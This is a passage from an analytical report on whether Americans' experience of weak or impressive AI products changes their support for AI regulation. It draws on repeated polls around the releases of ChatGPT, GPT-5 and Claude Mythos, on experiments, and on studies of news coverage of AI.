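This is only weak support for the learning claim, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not include use of AI among their predictors, and using AI does not seem to teach people much about it. Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for adults in general, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. If knowledge builds support for rules, people probably get most of that knowledge from sources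 other than their own chats with AI.

People may still learn something from using AI that a factual quiz misses, such as what AI could mean for them. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed a Pew survey of American workers from December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Workers who expected a major impact on others were more likely to expect one on themselves, by about 40 percentage points among light users of AI and 50 among heavy users. Ford concludes that using AI makes the risk more concrete to people, rather than reassuring them that AI cannot do their job.

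This conflicts with the complacency claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Pew asked whether the impact would be major, not whether it would be bad, so a worker who expected AI to make their job easier could give the same answer as one who expected to lose theirs. Heavy users may also have had jobs that AI was more likely to change, though Ford adjusted for industry, education and income. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks at the time, so these workers had mostly used other kinds of AI.

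### The nanotechnology precedent

In the 2000s, pollsters also saw a relationship between familiarity and support for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Few people knew much about it, but those who did tended to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers inferred that support would grow as more people heard about it, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis.

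In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues tested whether familiarity causes support by giving some Americans balanced information about nanotechnology and others none. The information did not make people more favourable overall. Those who favoured individualism and traditional hierarchies became more positive, while those with egalitarian and communal values became more negative. Early polls had linked familiarity with support because people who sought out information about nanotechnology already differed from everyone else, not because familiarity caused support.

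The same reasoning applies to AI users:

observed gap = effect of use + gap that existed before use.

The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users could overstate or understate the effect of using AI, because the two groups may have differed in their support for regulation beforehand. If the people who became heavy users were already eight points less supportive, using AI had no effect. If they were originally five points more supportive, using AI reduced their support by 13 points. The second case is possible because support for regulation in the seven-country study rose with education, and educated people may also be more likely to use AI.

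Haslberger and colleagues' randomised experiment also found an eight-point fall in support for limiting AI. The match is probably a coincidence, since they asked a different question in a different country.

Researchers could remove some of the most obvious selection bias by comparing workers whose employers require them to use AI with people in similar jobs whose employers do not. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of workers said their job required them to use AI, so these workers did not all choose it out of enthusiasm. The comparison would not be perfect, since people also choose their employers.

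Kahan and colleagues' result also suggests that more contact with AI may in the future divide people by their values without changing average support for regulation much. American views on AI regulation do not yet seem to have split that badly, since the Rutgers survey found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

### Three different things called regulation

Pollsters often ask about "regulation" in general, although the word can mean protecting consumers, making frontier models safe or slowing the whole technology down. The Johns Hopkins questions about human contact and labels mostly concern consumer protection. A person could support all of those measures and have no opinion on whether a government should test a model before its release.

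Polls about more powerful AI also find broad support for rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, more like the oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation.

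People also support specific proposals after hearing objections to them. In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults about five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Participants found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five.

Bans are less popular than regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American adults in May 2024 about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Two thirds agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% agreed that governments should ban them, and 41% disagreed. People who oppose a ban may therefore still support regulation, and a survey that asks only about bans would miss this.

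Answers about slowing AI down depend heavily on the question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports two of the results from 2023 below, and Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* a third from a few months later:

| Question | Date | For slowing, or "too fast" | For speeding up, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the pace of development is too fast, fine or too slow (AIMS) | 2023 | 49% | 2.5% |
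| Preference for slowing down or speeding up (AI Policy Institute) | 2023 | 72% | 8% |
| Slowing down or speeding up, with an argument for each (Verasight) | January 2024 | 47% | 24% |
| Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace (Pew) | February 2026 | 63% | 2% |

Pollsters asked the two questions about slowing down or speeding up only months apart, but the results differ by 25 points. Verasight told respondents that faster development could improve their lives and make the economy richer, while slower development would address safety risks. This probably made speeding up more attractive. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap. The two questions about pace measure how people judge AI's speed rather than whether they support a policy. A parent who thinks AI is moving too quickly for schools to keep up may not want a law that slows down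 AI labs.

These distinctions help explain the results for users. In the AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing it, but exposure had no significant relationship with support for banning smarter-than-human systems. Such bans are closer to frontier safety rules. Palm and colleagues found a much bigger difference in enthusiasm for development than in concern. Both results fit the contrast between the British and American experiments. Satisfied users may resist limits on AI without resisting rules against its misuse.

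There is still little evidence on how AI use relates to support for frontier safety rules. Annenberg, Johns Hopkins and Navigator Research break down their results by AI use, but only for questions about consumer protection or regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute breaks its results down by party, age and gender rather than by use. A pollster could fill this gap cheaply by asking the same people how often they use AI and what they think about testing frontier models.

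### Do people who think AI is weak want fewer rules?

The complacency claim is about what people think AI can do, and how often they use it is a poor measure of that. A daily user may think ChatGPT is a toy, while someone who has never tried it may be convinced that AI will soon surpass humans. The most direct test would be to ask people what they think AI can do and whether they support frontier safety rules, then see whether those who think AI is weak want fewer rules. No published survey appears to have reported this comparison.

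The closest is Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, an analysis of a German government survey from June 2023. The survey asked 1,506 people whether AI would produce content indistinguishable from human work, whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others, to estimate how the beliefs were connected. It gives these estimates for fear of losing control:

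| "AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work" | Strongly fear that AI will become uncontrollable | Fear it strongly or somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 44% | 64% |
| Somewhat disagree | 26% | 53% |
| Somewhat agree | 26% | 65% |
| Strongly agree | 50% | 76% |

People with the highest opinion of AI's abilities were the most afraid, as the complacency claim predicts. But those with the lowest opinion were more afraid than those with milder doubts. Some of them may tend to choose extreme answers, though that would not explain why so many chose the fearful extreme. They resemble the people the backlash claim describes, who think little of AI and still want it under control.

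The belief about AI's content had no measurable connection to support for legal requirements. In the researchers' measure of how much each answer contributes to another, it accounted for 13.3% of the variation in fear of losing control and 0.0% of the variation in support. Fear of losing control accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in support. That fear strongly predicted whether people thought the European Union's proposed AI Act was strict enough, but their opinion of the Act was only moderately related to wanting legal requirements. Among people who thought the Act too strict, 73% still wanted legal requirements, compared with 93% of those who thought it not strict enough.

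This is evidence against the complacency claim, but it isn't strong. About 90% of Germans in the survey wanted legal requirements, so there was little disagreement that differences in belief could explain. A yes-or-no question also can't separate people who want light rules from those who want to stop a dangerous model. And someone can think AI will write as well as a person without thinking it could help build a weapon.

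Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and 582 AI researchers the same questions about AI with subjective experience. The two groups' forecasts of when it would exist did not differ significantly, and the typical answer in both was an even chance by 2050. Yet only 41% of the researchers wanted immediate regulation of such systems, compared with 66% of the public. People can evidently agree on when a technology will arrive and disagree about what to do about it. But researchers also have careers at stake and know more about the subject, so their opinions are weak evidence of how ordinary people's beliefs affect support for regulation.

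Pollsters have for years asked most of the questions needed to test whether people who expect more from AI also want stricter rules. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) reported that Americans put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 54%, and that they had mixed views on whether to develop it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. A survey that asked about either the likelihood of high-level machine intelligence or the pace of development, along with a question on testing frontier models, could show whether the two attitudes are linked.

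Such a survey should ask separately about how capable people think AI is now and how capable they expect it to become. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are useless may still expect dangerous systems in five years, and could reasonably want rules in place before then. Someone else may be impressed by today's AI but believe progress is about to stop. If the complacency claim is right, people who think AI is weak and expect it to stay weak should be the least interested in frontier safety rules.

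## Surveys over time: did support move when capabilities did?

If weak products make people complacent, support for rules should have fallen after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and risen after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Testing this requires asking comparable samples the same question before and after each event. Such data on AI is rare because most surveys are run only once, according to Our World in Data. The questions that have been repeated show a large rise in concern and support around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, no fall after GPT-5, and at most a small rise after Mythos.

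A change between two polls is less certain than either poll alone. If their margins of error are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin on the change is

√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²).

Two polls of about 1,100 people, each accurate to within four points, can therefore differ by nearly six points through chance.

### Local officials on either side of ChatGPT

The most valuable survey covers policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) between the two waves.

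| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on the 18-point rise is about six points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A different mix of parties in the second wave is not a plausible explanation either, because support rose in both parties. The gap between them fell from 32 points to 16.

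The officials' perceived risk and support for regulation rose together, as both the complacency claim and the learning claim predict after an impressive release. But perceived risk and support for regulation are only loosely linked, since Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but differed on what government should do about them.

These officials will not write frontier safety rules. In the two waves combined, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Hatz and colleagues argue that local officials still matter because they influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington state.

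Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences between the waves, but they still consider it reasonable to expect further large jumps in support as AI advances. AI has advanced a lot since then, and surveys of the public partly test that forecast.

### Pew's series on concern

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results by age, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the exact dates. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

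| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the 14-point jump came later, between two surveys with the same wording. The December 2022 survey began about two weeks after ChatGPT's release and found no reaction to it, probably because most people hadn't heard of it yet. Concern then rose at some point in the first seven months of 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading, GPT-4 came out and AI was constantly in the news. Local officials' opinions may well have changed in the same months.

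Since summer 2023 the overall figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a large change would have been obvious. In those three years AI became far more capable and many more people used it. Under the learning claim, people learn to worry more from each generation of products, so concern should have kept rising.

Although the average stayed flat from 2023 to 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. People aged 30 to 49 are about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots every day, but their concern rose only three points, so young adults' greater use of chatbots may not explain their rise in concern.

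Fear of job losses fits the pattern among young people somewhat better. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase in any age group. But this fear does not explain why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned about AI in general, since slightly more of them expected job losses too.

### The AIMS survey and the months around GPT-4

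The AIMS survey, which asks Americans about AI and sentience, also has waves from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,232 adults surveyed in November and December 2021 with 1,169 different adults surveyed in April and May 2023. By the second wave, people felt significantly more threatened by AI, attributed more mental abilities to it and expected sentient AI sooner. They were also more opposed to building it. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans.

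In these data, beliefs about AI's abilities and the sense of threat rose together, as the complacency claim predicts, so people who thought AI more capable of having a mind were not simply more favourable to it. However, the waves are 17 months apart, and in that time a Google engineer publicly declared a chatbot sentient and prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development. Most of the survey's questions about slowing and regulating AI first appeared in mid-2023, in response to that debate, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

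Two polls came much closer to GPT-4's release. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% said yes. In April, a month after the release, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a very similar question, and 70% said yes (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*).

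A 15-point rise in three months is hard to believe given other answers in the same two polls. Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, while Elsey and Moss found 48%. Public opinion surely did not improve by 39 points in three months. Elsey and Moss offered more response options, and Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves. If differences between pollsters can produce a 39-point gap on that question, they can also produce the 15-point rise.

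### No fall after GPT-5

Two pollsters asked the same questions before and after August 2025. Quinnipiac University polled in April 2025 and again in March 2026, when it interviewed 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. YouGov polled 1,112 people in June 2025, with a margin of error of about four points (YouGov, 2025). Its next comparable poll, of 1,099 people, ended on 2 April 2026, just before Anthropic revealed Mythos (YouGov, 2026).

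| Question | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% | 74% | +5 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 47% | 46% | −1 |
| Worried about losing job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov, workers) | 35% | 36% | +1 |

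None of these measures fell by more than a point. If Quinnipiac's margin of error was similar in both years, the rise in support for regulation is just large enough to be statistically significant, and the other two rises in its poll are clearly significant. An earlier YouGov poll, from around March 2025, also suggests that support for regulation rose. About 71% then wanted AI to be more regulated, compared with 75% in spring 2026, and the share who wanted it "much more regulated" rose from about 41% to 48%.

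Many observers read GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing, but Americans still wanted at least as much regulation as before. This is the clearest evidence against the complacency claim as it applies to the public.

A defender of the claim has two good replies. First, support might have risen more without GPT-5. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, then stopped rising. GPT-5's launch could have stopped the rise by making AI look less formidable. But a rise of 13 points in six months was unlikely to continue for long anyway, and Quinnipiac's measures of harm kept rising.

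The other reply is that the second polls came seven months after the launch. If people relaxed in September 2025 and became worried again by Christmas, neither Quinnipiac nor YouGov would have detected the change. A short lull could still matter if it came while legislators were considering a bill. The launch could also have affected officials directly. That was Transformer's main concern, and polls of the public cannot test it.

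In Gallup's yearly survey for Bentley University, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Attitudes improved for two years while millions of people started using chatbots, as one would expect if pleasant use reassures people, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared within a year. Pew found almost no change in concern between 2023 and 2025, so the improvement may depend on how Gallup asks the question. The surveys are also too far apart to link the reversal to any one model.

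### At most a small rise after Mythos

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better data on Mythos because it surveyed mostly the same people before and after. It surveyed 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part in both waves. Following the same people removes differences caused by each poll reaching different respondents.

| View | Feb–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
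|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government regulates AI too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Support for more regulation may have risen slightly, but the confidence interval includes zero. Among people who answered both times, the estimated increase is a little larger, at 3.4 points, but still just short of statistical significance (−0.3 to +7.1). Pessimism about AI's effect on the country did not rise. The data are compatible with an increase in support of up to about seven points, but not with a jump like the one among local officials in 2023.

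Polls on the pace of AI show no sign of a jump either, though they are harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. In May, after Mythos, YouGov (2026) found 71%, then 65% on a similar question about three weeks later, which shows how much these figures vary.

Unlike ChatGPT, Mythos was available to hardly anyone. The public could learn about it only from the news, and many people may not have heard of it. The share of Annenberg respondents who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first wave and 76% in the second, and the share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. Mythos does not seem to have made ordinary Americans pay more attention to AI.

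### Was support already too high to rise?

By 2026 so many people wanted caution that few were left to persuade. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. In December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach. The polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend, but both predate Mythos. A measure near its upper limit cannot rise much, even after a powerful event, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

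One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the people who did not yet support regulation came to support it, on balance:

share won over = rise in support ÷ (100% − starting support).

The figure is 25 ÷ 57, or 44%, among Republican local officials and 9 ÷ 25, or 36%, among Democrats. In percentage points, the Republican shift is nearly three times as large as the Democratic one, mostly because Democrats had less room to move.

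For Annenberg's respondents after Mythos, the same calculation gives 2.5 ÷ 34.6, or about 7%. Even the top of the interval gives 21%, about half the 41% for all local officials in 2023. A ceiling therefore explains part of the weak response to Mythos, but probably not all of it. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people differ, and because those who still reject regulation after three years of debate are presumably the hardest to persuade.

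Ceiling effects also hide changes in strength of feeling. Someone who moves from wanting somewhat more regulation to wanting much more does not change the total share who want more. YouGov's "much more regulated" answer rose by about seven points while the total rose by four. Pollsters who report only the total will miss such changes, although a legislator may care more about them than about new supporters with no strong opinion.

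### Beliefs about what AI can do

Americans' beliefs about what AI can do have also changed, but slowly. Gallup found that from 2023 to 2026, the share who thought AI performed worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about equal to people. The share who thought AI was better than people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

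Many people also expect little further progress. In the spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals now and how it would compare in ten years. Of respondents, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the figures were 47% and 45%. The gap was larger for driving (14% now, 22% in ten years) and medical diagnosis (22% now, 31% in ten years). Judging by these answers, most people do not extrapolate from past improvement as the learning claim requires.

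The difference between two YouGov polls from the summer of 2026 may come from the wording of the questions rather than a change in how capable Americans thought AI was. At the start of June, 17% said AI's thinking and reasoning were better than humans', and in July 33% said AI could think better than the average person. Many people probably compared AI with the best human minds in June and with an ordinary person in July. In the July poll alone, the share who thought AI better ranged from 23%, when the comparison was with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, to 52%, when it was with Donald Trump.

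### What else moved in the same months

A before-and-after comparison measures everything that happened between the two surveys:

observed change = effect of the release + effect of all other events.

Fear of job losses is the most serious rival explanation. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, nearly three times the rise in the share who wanted more regulation. The share of workers worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Impressive AI may have caused that fear, in which case the fear is part of the effect of capability, but layoffs and a weak job market for graduates could equally have caused it.

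Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points between Annenberg's waves, during the same months when a Mythos effect should have appeared. Strong opposition rose most, from 31% to 44%. Views on regulation hardly changed, and people did not become clearly more dissatisfied with how government regulates AI. This is some evidence against the idea that resentment of AI will turn into demand for rules about models.

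Children's use of chatbots also became a political issue, but its influence is harder to trace. In summer 2026, 61% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be bad for children's safety online. The centre had not asked about this in the spring, so its data don't show whether the worry was growing.

News coverage and elections make the later polls harder to interpret. By the autumn surveys, the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, Trump had rejected the idea, and data centres had become prominent in several midterm races, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes. Voters who worried about AI in September might have been reacting to what a model could do, what an executive or candidate had said, or their electricity bills.

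Researchers could separate some of these causes with better timing. If a survey is already running when a company releases a major model, researchers can compare people who answered in the days before with people who answered in the days after. Job fears and electricity bills change little within a week, so they are unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two groups. The comparison could not separate the effect of the release from that of news coverage, and the survey would need several thousand respondents to detect a change of three or four points.

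### Autumn 2026, and how much people care

On 18 September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is close to the concern behind frontier safety rules. Americans were hopeful about AI's contribution to science, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

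An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults followed on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew's figure in February was 63% for too fast, but Pew had let people say they were unsure, and 16% did. Among those with an opinion, 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's thought AI was moving too fast. These results show no rise, and the two questions differ too much to establish a decline.

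The parties may be drifting apart on this question. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's later poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have influenced Republicans between the two polls, but the change of pollster could also explain the wider gap. There was no sign of a split on regulation by July, since the share of Republicans who told Annenberg that government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%.

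About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is weak evidence of high salience, because the question asked people to rate goals for AI policy without weighing AI against inflation or health care. Salience looked much lower on an earlier measure. In April 2023, when 70% of Americans supported a federal regulator, Elsey and Moss found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and fewer than one in ten worried a lot. Researchers would learn more about salience by repeating that question now than by running another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

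Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for on the issue. In the same AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

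## Media studies: coverage of AI's failures and feats, and its effect on opinion

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, and most of what they know about AI's blunders and its strongest feats comes from news and social media. Regular users also depend on coverage to learn about the strongest feats, because hardly anyone could try Claude Mythos when Anthropic revealed it, and someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes will never see a model break into a computer network.

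### How newspapers cover AI

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* faults coverage for not being critical enough, but also reports that many computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories and "killer robots". Researchers can help settle such disputes with content analyses, which sort articles by fixed rules.

The largest study suggests that coverage is more often positive than negative. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected 293,729 articles published by mainstream outlets around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. A machine-learning model labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. Fewer than 30% were negative, and positive articles were the most common throughout the period. But the labels describe an article's tone, not its assessment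 of AI. Many positive headlines were about start-ups that had won investment or awards, and many negative ones were about start-ups that had run out of money. Readers would learn little from either kind about whether AI is powerful or dangerous.

North American coverage is gloomier. For 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations, published between January 2022 and September 2024, Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models state each article's moral in a sentence, reduce it to keywords and label its sentiment. They did the same for 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Their statistical model gives these shares of negative articles:

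| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, such as a warning about risk or greed. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for sentiment. Americans therefore read more warnings about AI than people elsewhere largely because their newspapers are more negative about most subjects. Coverage of AI is slightly more favorable than other news, so public hostility is hard to blame on the press singling AI out.

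*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best count of AI's failures and successes in news coverage. It covers 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the year before ChatGPT's release. Of these, 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings and 57% mentioned AI that worked well. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity.

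The tone depended heavily on whom the journalists quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such people. Newspapers were already reporting disappointment with AI before most readers had used a chatbot. Some of the public's low opinion of AI may come from that older coverage rather than from consumer AI.

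### Failures and dangers in one category

Since ChatGPT, researchers have paid more attention to the risks in news stories than to the blunders. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to summarise the harms in articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and to sort them into seven categories from a risk list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On a test sample of 300 harms, the model's choices closely matched the researchers' own. One article could fall into several categories. The five largest in American coverage were:

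| Category of risk | Share of American articles |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

Lee and Park, in *Framing Generative AI*, also found that social and economic effects were the most frequent topic in two American newspapers.

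The category most relevant to the complacency claim, "safety, failures and limitations", combines stories about chatbots that give silly answers with stories about models that might escape human control. The examples that Allaham and colleagues quote suggest that left-leaning outlets wrote more about AI's lack of ability and its flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about dangerous capabilities and extinction. In the Annenberg surveys, Democrats wanted considerably more regulation than Republicans, the opposite of what we would expect if stories about weak AI made readers complacent. This pattern does not support the complacency claim, though the parties' general attitudes to regulation probably explain most of the difference, and the comparison of outlets rests on a few examples rather than a count.

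These analyses have no category for low-quality AI-generated content ("slop"). None extends past July 2025, so they miss the launch of GPT-5 and the news about Mythos. They also leave out social media, where people share clips of chatbots failing at riddles. No published analysis appears to show whether Americans now see more of AI's failures or more of its feats.

Coverage may also influence views of AI less than views of other subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that people's media habits and ideology predicted their opinions of climate science much better than their opinions of AI science. But people choose what they read, so measuring the effect of coverage requires an experiment.

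### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that stories about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. If so, publicity for frontier safety rules might weaken support for consumer protection. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

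The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The closest they came was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones.

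A few headlines can change what people think AI is capable of, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the main text of their article reports results only for beliefs about risks and benefits. Other messages do affect support for rules. People who read about AI's environmental harms become more supportive of regulating it, and in the American study of workers with an algorithmic boss, favourable comments about AI still affected policy views days later.

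### Messages that might make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

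Jobs came first and children also did well, while existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The simplest way to score such a test is

score = (times picked as most likely − times picked as least likely) ÷ times shown.

This measure scores the 18 messages relative to each other, so the weakest would have a negative score even if all of them made people eager to sign a petition. The test therefore shows that extinction is a weaker appeal than jobs, but extinction may still have some appeal. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines change beliefs. The test had no control group, and respondents were only predicting their own behaviour.

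Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and wrote their paper as a guide for people who want to mobilise the public, so they are not neutral observers. They take existential risk seriously, but recommend starting with jobs and children and then directing the resulting pressure towards safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also cover more severe risks. This strategy applies the backlash claim. It could fail in the way Leicht expects, and they concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

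Their focus groups point to another obstacle. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Mutz found the same attitude among the unemployed in the 1990s.

News of a specific tragedy may do more than general AI safety news to turn people's attention to regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the major AI safety events of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 after reports linked a Californian teenager's suicide to a chatbot. These reports may be one reason support for regulation did not fall after GPT-5 launched earlier that month, though search data cannot show what the searchers wanted or whether they stayed interested.

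People rank their worries about AI differently when asked about concern rather than action. For *Study Report*, an article on the site Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job losses. Low-quality generated content was not in the top four, even though it is probably the AI failure people see most often. Respondents who said they knew more about AI were no more or less concerned than the rest. Of all respondents, 43% were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more worried about themselves.

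### When users do not recognise themselves

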